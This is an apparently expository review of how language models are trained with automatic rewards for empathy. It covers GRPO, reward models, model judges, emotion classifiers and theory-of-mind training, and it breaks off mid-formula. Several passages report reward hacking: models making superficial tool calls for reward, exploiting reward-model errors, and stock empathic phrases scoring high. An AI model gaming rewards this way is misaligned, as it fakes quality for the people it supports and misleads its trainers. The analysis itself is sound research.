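# Verifiable rewards for empathy: what can be scored automatically and what the scores miss

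## Background: how language models are rewarded, and what empathy means

A verifiable reward is a score that a program gives a language model's output by a stated procedure, without asking a person each time. Developers first trained models on such rewards in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Researchers have since applied the method to empathy and other interpersonal qualities. They take the score from a text classifier, a written checklist or a simulated user, which is a second language model that plays a person with a problem. Researchers do not yet know how well these scores match the judgement of real people, or what else changes in a model trained on them.

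Suppose a user writes that they shouted at a friend last night and feel awful. One reply tells them that anybody under so much strain would have snapped, that feeling bad shows how much they care, and that they should go easy on themselves. Another tells them that it makes sense to feel awful after an argument with someone who matters, that the shouting probably hurt, and that a short apology today might help. To train a model on this message, a developer needs a numerical score for each reply.

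If the user had asked for 17 times 24, scoring would be easy, because 408 would earn the reward and every other answer would earn nothing. The message about the friend has no answer key. The better reply depends on facts missing from the message, such as what the friend had done and whether the user wants comfort or advice. Two people who sent the same words could reasonably prefer different replies. The same person might like the first reply tonight and the second a week later. The friend also has a stake but is not in the conversation. A developer could ask a hundred people to choose a reply and store the result, but that would be a record of opinions rather than a fact that a right answer has to match.

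### How a reward changes a model

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, so the same message can lead to many different replies. Reinforcement learning shifts those probabilities. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) gives the standard definitions, in which a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation, and learning is the search for the policy with the highest expected reward. For a language model, the situation is the conversation so far, the action is the reply, and the policy is the model itself.

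During training, the model samples several replies to a prompt, and a scoring procedure gives each a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward replies more likely and low-reward replies less likely, and the process repeats with another prompt. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate written examples. Here the model has no ideal reply to imitate, so the reward has to reflect everything the developers want.

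A common version of the loop is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), most systems that train on verifiable rewards use it. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how a reply did against the other replies to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

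Say the policy writes four replies to the message about the friend, and they receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5. The standard deviation is about 0.224 if we average the squared differences over all four replies, as *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) does. The advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The update makes the last two replies more likely and the first two less likely, and it gives the most weight to the lowest- and highest-scoring replies.

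Each reward counts only relative to the others in its group. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 would give exactly the same four advantages as evenly spaced rewards much further apart, so small differences that are mostly noise still change the model as much as large ones. This matters little when answers are scored simply as right or wrong, but it matters more when the scores of four decent replies to an unhappy person differ by a hundredth of a point.

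Two mechanisms keep the updates small. First, the algorithm compares each reply's probability before and after the update, and gives no credit for further change once the ratio leaves a set range around 1. Second, a KL penalty grows as the policy drifts from a frozen reference copy of the model. Weakening this penalty lets the policy drift further to gain reward, which can make the model better or worse.

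The older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the value model, to predict from each point in a reply how much reward is still to come. It computes the advantage from that prediction and the reward. GRPO replaces the value model with the group's average reward, which saves the memory and computation of a network usually about as large as the policy.

In *DeepSeekMath*, researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Afterward, the majority answer across many samples was right more often, but the chance that at least one sample was right did not rise. The researchers concluded that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, and had probably not added any basic ability. If the same holds for conversation, a reward for empathy makes some of the model's existing ways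 of replying more common, and the choice of scorer determines which ones.

### Rewards learned from human choices

Before checkable rewards spread, the number usually came from a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices to predict how good a reply is. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the recipe. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. Each ranking splits into pairs (36 of them for nine replies), and the reward model learns to give the preferred reply in a pair the higher number. The Bradley-Terry formula connects the numbers with the choices:

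P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two replies, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If reply A scores one point more than reply B, the predicted probability that a labeller will pick A is 73%. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual choices as likely as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. The OpenAI researchers set the zero point by shifting the scale so that replies written by the labellers averaged 0.

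Such a model inherits the limits of its labellers. In the OpenAI study, labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which the researchers considered high for so complex a task. The researchers also pointed out that the labellers had not written the prompts and so could misread what a user intended. A contractor can judge whether a reply to the message about the friend reads as kind, but cannot know whether it helped the sender. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already warned about testing a model with the same labellers who supplied its training data. A good result on such a test shows that the model fits their ratings, but not that the ratings capture what matters.

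A proxy is a quantity that stands in for the quality a developer wants, and reward hacking means raising the proxy without improving the quality. Training reinforces any reply that scores high, even when the score comes from an error in the reward model. For instance, if a reward model had learned to link warm phrases with high ratings, a reply to the unhappy friend that contained little else could score near the top. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives reward hacking as a reason for keeping learned reward models out of its training on reasoning. A later stage used them for general requests, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because the team had found that more steps on a learned preference reward could lead to hacking.

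### Rewards from checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, a developer can replace the reward model with a program that compares the final number in a solution with the known answer, or runs the submitted code against test cases. Researchers had tried this before, but *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Its reward was 10 points for a correct reply and 0 for any other. The roughly 30,000 training prompts were school and competition mathematics problems and instructions with constraints that a program can test.

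The gains were modest and mostly in the areas the team had targeted. The smaller of two models, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on a standard set of school word problems. The team also tried adding a reward model's score to the check, found the results noisier, and advised against it.

DeepSeek obtained a much larger effect with a first model, R1-Zero. It gave equal weight to rewards for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning inside the required markers, and it used no human examples of reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) credits this success with making rule-based rewards prominent.

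Rewards can still be flawed proxies when answers are checked automatically. Automatic checkers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes corrections for both kinds of error. The *Tulu 3* team used a plain test of correctness as the reward, but average scores across its tests still fell in most cases when the policy drifted far from its starting point.

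Reward hacking also occurs when developers reward something other than the final answer. *VTool-R1* (2025) trained models to use image tools while answering questions about charts and tables. Models rewarded for successful tool calls made calls that superficially met the criterion but contributed nothing to the reasoning. When the researchers penalised incorrect tool use instead, the models stopped using the tools. Both rules were explicit, but neither measured whether the tools helped the models reason.

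*Sailing by the Stars* cites work in which random and even incorrect rewards improved some models, including Qwen2.5-Math, about as much as correct ones. A better test score after training is therefore weak evidence that the reward measured what its name suggests. To show that it did, a study needs a comparison run with a different or meaningless reward.

### From correct answers to supportive replies

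The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules to score answers wherever rules could settle the matter, and a learned reward model for questions with no definite right answer, such as creative writing. The message about the friend is the second kind of question. A month later, *DeepSeek-R1* described reliable rewards for tasks such as writing as hard to construct, and warned that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on.

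Laboratories had reasons to want verifiable rewards for conversation. Human comparisons are expensive, and developers have to keep collecting them because a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy changes. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* lists two things that verifiable rewards remove: the cost of gathering human preferences, and the subjectivity of those preferences. The first advantage carries over to conversation, since a program can score a million replies overnight. The second is doubtful, because a supportive reply has no answer fixed in advance, as a sum does, and somebody still has to decide what the program should count.

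The main testing ground is emotional support conversation, in which a system talks over several turns with a person who is upset, perhaps about a quarrel, exams or the future, and tries to ease the distress and help with its cause. This is harder to score than a single reply because a score at the end of the dialogue does not show which turn earned it. Earlier systems learned from annotated counselling conversations or followed fixed templates, and in *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) criticise them for scarce data, rigid dialogues and poor generalisation. They instead use the feeling reported by a simulated user as the reward, though it is disputed whether such a number counts as "verifiable".

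In a 2007 experiment by Broekens, people's emotional feedback sped up an agent's learning in a simple grid world. Moerland and two colleagues, one of them Broekens, mention this experiment but had found few other examples of emotion used as a teaching signal by 2017. They left open whether emotion would be a workable channel for feedback.

### What psychologists call empathy

Anyone who wants to score empathy has to choose among many definitions. Cuff, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Empathy*, compared 43 of them and wrote that the inconsistency harms both research and practice. The differences they list include whether empathy is thought or feeling, and whether it has to result in any behaviour. *The role of empathy in shared intentionality* adds uses of the word that range from copying another person's posture to feeling distress at their suffering. Four senses matter for scoring replies.

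Recognising an emotion means knowing another person's internal state. *An emotion-differentiated perspective on empathy with the emotion specific empathy questionnaire* takes this sense of empathy from the psychologist Daniel Batson and lists other names for it, including cognitive empathy, perspective taking and empathic accuracy.

Sharing an emotion means feeling it too, which psychologists usually call affective empathy. *Convergent Neural Correlates of Empathy and Anxiety During Socioemotional Processing* describes sharing an emotion as "I feel what you feel" and recognising an emotion as "I understand what you feel".

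Empathy can include expressing understanding as well as having it. *Exploration and confirmation of the latent variable structure of the Jefferson scale* describes a definition from medical education that requires a clinician to understand the patient's experience, be able to communicate that understanding, and intend to help. The definition does not require the clinician to feel the patient's pain.

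Perceived empathy is how understood and cared for the recipient feels. *The Role of Parenting Styles and Empathy in the Perpetration of Cyberbullying*, a study of adolescents, touches on this, since it counts helping the other person feel understood as part of empathy.

People can have one of these without the others. A bully may recognise shame accurately and exploit it, and a tired doctor may say the right thing while feeling nothing. The review *The Dual Facets of Emotion Perception in Adult Attachment Representations* treats cognitive and affective empathy as partly separable, though each influences the other. A scorer built for one sense therefore cannot be used to measure the others without evidence that they correlate.

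*Empathy AI in healthcare* notes that many aspects of empathy are unobservable, and suggests looking at specific behaviours such as nodding or asking follow-up questions. A system that only writes text can still ask follow-up questions. It can also show recognition, at least in the sense of identifying the right emotion: if a reply to the person who shouted mentions guilt, one can ask that person whether they felt guilty. Any reader can judge expressed understanding from the text. A reply can also produce perceived empathy, but the evidence for it has to come from the recipient, because a third party reading the transcript can only guess what the recipient felt.

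This kind of evidence cannot establish sharing, because a system can produce the sentence "my heart sank when I read that" whether or not it feels anything. Nor can it establish the intention to help in the medical definition. For the two replies about the quarrel, a program could check whether each one mentions the user's guilt and responds to it, but somebody would have to ask the user whether they felt understood.

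## What "verifiable" means when no answer is correct

For the sum 17 times 24, nobody needs to ask what "verifiable" means, since anyone who doubts the score can redo the multiplication. A reply to the person who shouted at a friend has no 408. Wang and colleagues nevertheless call the mood of their simulated user a "verifiable emotion reward". Whether the name fits depends on which property a reader has in mind. Someone who calls a score verifiable may mean any of these:

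- The scorer compares the reply with a fact that does not depend on the scorer.
- A fixed rule decides the score and leaves nothing to judgement.
- Scoring the same reply again gives the same number.
- The scorer shows the reasoning behind the number, so that a reader can look for mistakes.
- People who judge the reply themselves reach the same verdict.

The sum has all five. Other scorers have some of them:

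| Scorer | Checks a fact | Fixed rule | Same on a rerun | Visible reasoning | Agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Yes, for the inputs tested | Yes | Nearly always | Yes | Mostly, on whether the code works |
| Word-count rule | Yes, the length | Yes | Yes | Yes | On the count, not on quality |
| Tag-format check | Yes, the markers | Yes | Yes | Yes | On the format, not on the thinking inside |
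| Model judge at temperature zero | Not for empathy | Only the prompt is fixed | Usually | If the prompt asks for it | Needs measuring |
| Simulated user's mood | No | Only the prompt is fixed | Needs measuring | Yes | Needs measuring |

A unit test, which runs code on a chosen input and checks the result, is the closest to checking a sum, but it covers only the inputs that somebody thought of. If a sorting function is tested only on 3, 1, 2, a version that always returns 1, 2, 3 will pass.

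A word-count rule, such as one point for any reply under 50 words, also checks a fact. If the user asked for a short reply, the count shows whether the model complied. Otherwise, the rule only reflects the developer's opinion about good replies, even though the program applies it without error.

The tag-format check comes from Wang and colleagues' own training. In one version, the model had to write its thoughts between two markers before replying, and a reply that broke the format earned no reward. This is the only part of their reward that an ordinary program can check by itself. It doesn't measure the quality of the thoughts, so three words of filler between the markers pass just as a careful plan does.

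A model judge at temperature zero is harder to classify. Temperature sets how much chance enters when a model picks each token. At zero the model should always pick the most probable one, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, so the same input should give the same output, but sometimes it does not. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that at temperature zero GPT-4o-mini still had a flip rate of 2.8% and GPT-4.1-mini 7.9%, compared with 13.3% and 13.9% at temperature one. The likely causes are tiny rounding differences and the way a provider batches requests. Larger models vary too. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three frontier models rescore the same 15 pieces of essay grading at temperature zero, and only Claude 4.6 Opus was effectively deterministic.

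A stable average can hide changes in individual scores. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that rerunning the unchanged model judge in Arena-Hard, a benchmark for comparing chatbots, moved the total by about a point but changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes. That is acceptable if the only goal is to rank chatbots. It is a problem for GRPO, which uses each reply's own score.

Even if a model judge always gave a reply the same score, it would not have a fixed rule in the way a word count does. The prompt stays the same, but the network's parameters determine how the prompt and the reply become a score, which no reader can work out by hand.

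The simulated user's emotion score also has no fact to match. After each reply, the simulator writes "inner thoughts" to justify the change in the score, so a reader can inspect some reasoning. But if the score rises by twelve points, no real person feels less guilty, and rerunning the simulator can confirm only that it produces the same number again.

### A repeatable score can measure the wrong thing

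Psychology and education researchers use the standard terms reliability, for how closely repeated or independent measurements agree, and construct validity, for how well a score measures the quality it is named after. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies both ideas to model judges, using a list by Jacobs and Wallach. The case for construct validity depends on whether the score looks plausible, covers every relevant aspect of the quality, correlates with other measures of it, predicts what the quality ought to predict and supports what researchers already know about it. It also depends on what happens when people use the score.

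Suppose a program gives a reply one point for each of the phrases "I hear you", "makes sense" and "understandable" that it contains. A person who shouted at a friend feels awful. The reply "I hear you. It's understandable, and it makes sense that you feel proud." earns 3 points, while "It makes sense to feel awful after shouting at someone who matters to you." earns 1. The program is perfectly reliable because it gives the same scores every time, but it gives the higher score to the reply that names the wrong emotion.

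A small edit can make the score wrong in either direction. If we change "awful" to "proud" in the second reply, it still scores 1 even though it no longer shows understanding, but changing "It makes sense to feel awful" to "Of course you feel awful" lowers the score to 0 even though the meaning is the same.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn these two kinds of edit into two measurements:

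S = P(the verdict stays the same, given an edit that preserves the quality)

R = P(the verdict changes, given an edit that changes the quality)

A valid judge needs both a high S and a high R. A thermometer stuck at one reading has S = 1 and R = 0. The researchers prove that neither number limits the other, so evidence that a judge is stable can't show that it responds to the changes it should. They tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, and human annotators decided which edits changed the right verdict. At comparable settings, the judges had an S of 0.945 but an R of only 0.319, which means they missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered. These figures may not hold for empathy, but swapping "awful" for "proud" would test a judge in the same way.

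A judge that always picked the reply shown first would be perfectly repeatable but still biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges at temperature zero. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test–retest reliability above 0.95 but strongly favoured replies because of their position in the pair. Averaging more runs does not remove this kind of error. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that the judges' scores were precise but off in a direction particular to each judge, and that repetition only made the biased estimate more precise.

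Agreement with people needs care as well, because some of it arises by chance. If two raters each call 90% of replies good at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, so κ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons with expert labels, Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human label 84.9% of the time, but its κ was 0.511. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports separately how consistent a judge is when the prompt varies and how well it matches human ratings.

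### The argument for verifiable emotion rewards

The case that Wang and colleagues make for their reward rests on three premises:

1. The score follows from a stated procedure.
2. Such a score resists reward hacking better than an opaque reward model does.
3. Raising the score therefore raises empathy.

Reading the code and prompts is enough to settle most of premise 1, but finding out whether reruns agree requires an experiment. Premises 2 and 3 are entirely empirical because they concern what happens during training and how people respond to the result.

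Wang and colleagues describe each change in the emotion score as "deterministically derived through principled reasoning steps", which take into account the simulated user's persona, the dialogue so far and the user's goals. They also released their code and prompts. The premise is sound to the extent that a critic can see what the simulator had to consider, read the inner thoughts it generates and point to the step that went wrong. Nobody can do that with a reward model's score alone, or with a contractor's two-year-old ranking of two replies.

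But the procedure consists of instructions to a language model, DeepSeek-V3 by default, and a different model given the same instructions could produce a different score. Rescoring saved dialogues would test the claim that the procedure is "deterministic", and the results for judges at temperature zero are a good reason to do so. The inner thoughts don't guarantee much either, because the same model writes both the thoughts and the score, and nothing forces the score to follow from the thoughts the way 408 follows from the multiplication.

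The best argument about reward hacking comes from tasks with true verification. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a deterministic verifier leaves no reward-model error to exploit, so the only remaining failure is an output that passes the check without being correct. Its examples are mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games. Wang and colleagues add two arguments. They trained against simulated users with many personas and aims, which makes it harder for one trick to please them all, and they report that their models' scores did not rise merely because the replies got longer.

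Emotional support differs from the tasks on that list because the emotion score comes from a neural network, and the policy can exploit the network's errors just as it can exploit a reward model's. Varying the personas may not help much if the same model plays all of them.

Training can go wrong even when a true program computes the reward. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training on such rewards, describes one that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Repeatability could even make hacking easier, because a model can learn to exploit a consistent scoring error more easily than a random one. To test premise 2 fairly, researchers could train the same model twice on the same dialogues, once with each kind of reward, and have people rate the replies at several points during training.

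As evidence that a higher score means more empathy, Wang and colleagues point out that the simulator's scores correlate with an established psychological questionnaire and with ratings of empathy in single utterances. Agreement with other measures of empathy is one kind of evidence on Jacobs and Wallach's list. Wang and colleagues also found that the trained models used more praise and more empathetic strategies, and they describe this as a move to "genuine empathy". If the score tracks empathy and the model cannot cheat, raising the score should make the model more empathetic.

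However, a correlation among ordinary replies may not hold after training, because training favors replies that score unusually high. The score also measures something slightly different from empathy. Wang and colleagues prompted the model to improve its friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. For the person who shouted, hearing that they did nothing wrong might improve their mood the most, even if the reply shows little understanding of what they feel.

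A better judge would not fix this kind of mismatch. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an attempt to count false claims by AI agents. The judge flagged any statement that conflicted with the truth, even when an agent was correctly reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges made the same error when the researchers scored them the same way, because the question was wrong. The error also affected one side of the comparison more than the other, so it biased the result instead of just adding noise.

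### How much of a preference people can write down

Rules and written criteria can reward only what somebody has managed to put into code or words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, a paper from Stanford published in October 2026, estimate how much that leaves out. They divide people's preference for a text X into four parts:

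P(X) = V(X) + A(X) + T(X) + ε(X)

V is the part that a program can check. A is the part that people can describe in words, so a model judge can score it. T is the part that people share but cannot easily describe, and ε is noise and personal preference. For example, if the question is whether a scientific paper will be widely cited, V might include whether its experiments are reproducible, A might include whether it compares its method with suitable alternatives, and T might include the elegance of its presentation.

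The researchers collected judgements that people had already made, such as votes, prizes, accepted papers and merged code changes, instead of asking anyone to rate texts. The dataset has 2.8 million texts from seven fields and 317 million judgements. About 16 million of these are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes, and the rest are totals of votes and other engagement. The researchers used the dataset to build 42 prediction tasks.

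For each task, several algorithms generated criteria that might explain people's choices. The researchers turned each criterion into both a program and a prompt for a model judge, and trained three predictors. The first uses only the programs' results (V). The second also uses the judge's scores (VA). The third, which they call the full model, uses both and also learns from the text (VAT). The three correspond roughly to training with verifiable rewards, with a model judge's feedback, and with a reward model trained on human choices.

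The researchers compare the predictors by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen one that people did not prefer. Guessing gives 0.5, so they measure how far each predictor gets beyond that:

articulable share = (AUC of VA − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

For upvotes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, the programs reached 0.609, programs and written criteria together 0.665, and the full model 0.792. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, programs alone account for about 37% of the full model's gain. Adding the written criteria brings the articulable share to 0.165 / 0.292, or about 57%. The remaining 43% is preference that the full model could predict from the text but the programs and criteria could not.

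By this measure, at least 85% of preference can be articulated in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61 to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The share varies more between tasks than between fields, and the unarticulated part reached 28% on one coding task. Experts' selections were the easiest to put into words and crowd votes the hardest. Programs did badly even on some tasks that seem suited to them. When predicting whether maintainers would accept a change to their software, checks such as unit tests reached an AUC of only 0.550, compared with 0.692 for the full model.

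Adding still more criteria would probably have helped little on the Reddit stories. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was levelling off at about 0.668. Better prompts for the judges added at most 0.05 on any task. The researchers also looked for features that predict votes without reflecting quality, such as the time of posting, and corrected for them.

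Their most important claim for training is that stressing articulated criteria loses the unarticulated part, while the reverse does not happen. To test it, they had language models write many candidate texts for each prompt, mixed in real ones, and ranked them all with both VA and the full model. The text ranked first by the full model was on average at the 71st percentile of VA's ranking, and the text ranked first by VA was at the 69th percentile of the full model's. The difference is 2.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 4.2), and it disappeared on mathematics answers.

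This is weak evidence for a claim about training. Nobody rated the generated texts, and the researchers left a reinforcement learning run to future work. They also acknowledge that the coarse scale of the criterion scores could have produced the difference. Their results on human-written texts are stronger. When the two models chose different Reddit stories for the same prompt, the readers' favourite was the full model's choice about 1.5 times as often as it was VA's.

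The estimated shares also have limits. They rest on the 28 tasks for which the researchers had a full model, and each gap uses the better of that model's two versions, which probably widens the gaps a little. In a stricter test on 13 tasks, the researchers removed the part of the full model's score that overlapped with suspect features, and the model then scored higher than the written criteria on only three. They call this test deliberately conservative because a longer story may also be a better one, and they treat the other ten results as uninformative. Algorithms found all the criteria, so a list written by an expert might capture more. The researchers do not claim to have shown that the gap is tacit knowledge as a person holds it.

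Spangher and colleagues did not test empathy, so applying their result to empathy requires three assumptions. The first is that people share unstated standards for supportive replies, as readers apparently do for stories. The second is that criteria written by counsellors would leave out about as much as the ones the algorithms found. The third is that a difference between two rankings would lead to a change in a trained model.

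The choice of comparison also matters, because upvotes come from a crowd of onlookers and a supportive reply is meant for one person. The closest parallel in the data may be Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, where the person who asked a question can accept an answer. The paper's formula gives an articulable share of about 88% for accepted answers, but a programmer can run an answer to see whether it works. The equation also groups personal preference with noise in ε, so if two people sent the same message but wanted different replies, that difference would count as part of the remainder.

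## Scoring the reply itself with labels, classifiers and written criteria

Empathy is easier to score against an answer key when the question is narrow. A dataset can record what a person feels, but no dataset holds the answer to what to say in reply. Researchers have built rewards that range from comparing a single word with a key to having a model judge apply a written checklist to a whole reply. Broader rewards cover more of what people want from a supportive reply, but a program can check less of it.

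### Answers with a key

Emotion recognition has the simplest answer key, a dataset's emotion labels. *R1-Omni* (Zhao, Wei and Bo, 2025) gave a small model video clips with sound and asked which emotion was most obvious. An answer earned one point for matching the dataset's label and another for putting the reasoning and the label inside the required markers. The 15,306 training clips, mostly from films, had labels but no explanations.

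For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same base model on the same clips. On test clips from one of the film datasets, the model trained with rewards got 65.8% of the emotions right and the fine-tuned model got 60.2%. On recordings of actors speaking set sentences, which neither model had trained on, the figures were 43.0% and 29.3%, so the gain carried over to a new test. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the reward, because the rewarded model had first been trained on a separate set of 580 annotated clips meant to teach it to explain its answers. A model trained only on those 580 clips got 29.0% on the actors' recordings, about the same as the model fine-tuned on all the film clips.

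Other researchers have tried to score the reasoning as well as the final answer. *Facial-R1* (2025) rewards the right label and the right action units, which are standard codes for facial movements such as a raised brow. *Emotion-Coherent Reasoning for Multimodal LLMs via Emotional Rationale Verifier* (2025) criticises earlier rewards for focusing on the final answer, and adds a reward for explanations that fit the emotion.

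*EmoGavel* (2026) creates its answer key by planting errors in text, so the key records which version is better, which words are wrong and what the original words were. The model earns a point for choosing the better text. If it chooses correctly, it can earn more for finding the wrong words and repairing them, which a program scores by how much the model's words overlap with the answer key. For example, if the planted error is three words long and the model marks two of them and nothing else, its precision is 1, its recall is 2/3, and the F1 score that combines them is 0.8. The scoring uses no reward model. However, the program can score finding and repairing only when the errors were planted. For naturally occurring examples, it can check only the choice.

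Stories about what people believe can provide another kind of answer key. In a classic psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Sally will look in the basket because she doesn't know Anne moved the marble. Psychologists call the ability to work this out theory of mind. Nesting the beliefs makes the question harder. "Where does Anne think Sally thinks the marble is?" is a second-order question, and a fourth-order question nests four beliefs. A program can generate thousands of these stories with their answers.

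In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 3,200 theory-of-mind questions. A model gained 2 points for a correct answer and lost 2 for a wrong one, and it gained or lost 1 point for its format. The generated stories included questions only up to third order, but accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 23.8% to 85.8% for the smallest model and from 28.8% to 82.8% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model also improved from 54.7% to 74.0% on ToMi, a test it had not trained on.

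The smaller models became more accurate while dropping most of their reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one test rose from 40.7% to 79.2%, while its responses became 88.4% shorter. In most cases, plain fine-tuning on the correct answers worked at least as well as reinforcement learning, and it brought the 7-billion-parameter model to 94.0% on the fourth-order questions. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can pass these tests without tracking anyone's beliefs.

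Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, found much less transfer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each combination of three theory-of-mind tests, producing seven trained models. Training on FANToM, a test about conversations that characters join and leave, raised accuracy on that test from 27.0% to 91.5%. On OpenToM, which none of the seven had trained on, they scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model. Transfer also stopped when the answer format changed. On questions about the same kind of conversation that asked for a list of characters who knew some fact, the best trained model scored 45.9%, compared with 43.0% before training.

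One of their models, trained on first- to third-order questions, answered 94.2% of fourth-order questions correctly but only 73.3% of first-order ones. Anyone who can follow four nested beliefs can follow one, so the model was probably using some pattern in the way the program writes its stories. Such patterns may also explain why Lu and colleagues saw transfer, if their new tests had more in common with the training stories. Both studies scored short answers about fictional characters, so we don't know whether the training would help a model talk to someone who is upset.

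Items from emotional-intelligence tests could serve as rewards in the same way. An item might describe a person who shouted at a friend and ask which of four actions would help most. A program can compare the choice with the answer key, but the key is usually the opinion of an expert panel or the most common answer in a large sample. Training on these items would teach a model to agree with the panel or the majority about four given options, but in a conversation the model has to come up with the options itself.

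### Why the right label is not yet a good reply

Suppose the correct label for the message about the friend is "guilty". One model writes "You feel guilty, and so you should." Another writes "It makes sense to feel guilty after shouting at someone who matters to you." Both replies earn the point because they recognise the emotion. The label also leaves out why the person feels guilty and whether they want comfort or advice.

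*Kardia-R1* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) shows that a system can recognize emotions more accurately than another and still write replies that score lower for empathy. Several systems were asked to choose among 32 emotion labels and to write a reply, which GPT-5-mini scored for empathy. ReflectDiffu, a system built for empathetic dialogue, chose the right label 30.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for GPT-4o. But its replies scored 1.81 for empathy, while GPT-4o's scored 3.29.

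With 32 labels, the correct label is also open to argument. In one of the paper's examples, a married woman has refused the advances of a good friend's boyfriend. She is glad she did the right thing and feels bad for her friend. The dataset's label is "caring", which was also GPT-4o's answer, but Yuan and colleagues' trained model answered "faithful". Yuan and colleagues praise "faithful" as the better reading, but their reward rule gives it 0 and GPT-4o's answer 1.

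### Classifiers that look for empathy in the text

A text classifier scores the reply directly. It is a model that people have trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, built the best-known set of categories for this purpose, EPITOME. They looked at online forums where people with mental health problems support one another, and rated each reply from 0 to 2 (absent, weak or strong) on three ways of expressing empathy:

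- Emotional reactions express warmth, compassion or concern. Naming one's own feeling counts as strong.
- Interpretations communicate an understanding of what the other person feels. "I understand how you feel" is weak, and naming the feeling is strong.
- Explorations ask about feelings or experiences that the person hasn't mentioned. "What happened?" is weak, and a question about a particular feeling is strong.

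A year later, the same group used the scores as a reward in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2021). They trained a model called PARTNER to rewrite a supporter's draft by inserting or replacing sentences. The reward was mainly the rise in EPITOME score from the draft to the new version. It also favored fluent text, sentences that fit with the rest of the reply, and replies specific to the original post.

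Those other parts matter because stock phrases can satisfy the empathy definitions. A draft reply to the person who shouted, "A short apology today might help," contains none of the three mechanisms and scores 0 out of 6. Read literally, the definitions would give it a full 6 if it began with three more sentences: "I feel so sad for you. You must be heartbroken. Are you feeling lonely tonight?" The first names the writer's own emotion, the second names an inferred feeling, and the third asks about a particular feeling, so each earns 2 points. None of them mentions the friend, the shouting or the guilt, and all three would fit almost any sad post. A trained classifier that also takes the post as input might mark them down for this. But under the definitions, the score depends on how explicitly a reply expresses understanding, so a confident wrong guess can score as high as a right one.

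In a recent experiment, a classifier-based reward went wrong during training. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, first observed that language models repeat themselves when they give support. They trained a classifier for each of ten tactics, such as emotional validation, advice, questioning and paraphrasing, on about 3,000 hand-labelled sentences. In real conversations, language models reused a tactic in the next turn 50 to 56% of the time, compared with 27% for human supporters. More repetition was also weakly correlated with users being less willing to return (−0.29).

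Their training method, MINT, rewards a reply for being good and for differing from the supporter's previous turn. In its most successful version the reward is

R = Q + D

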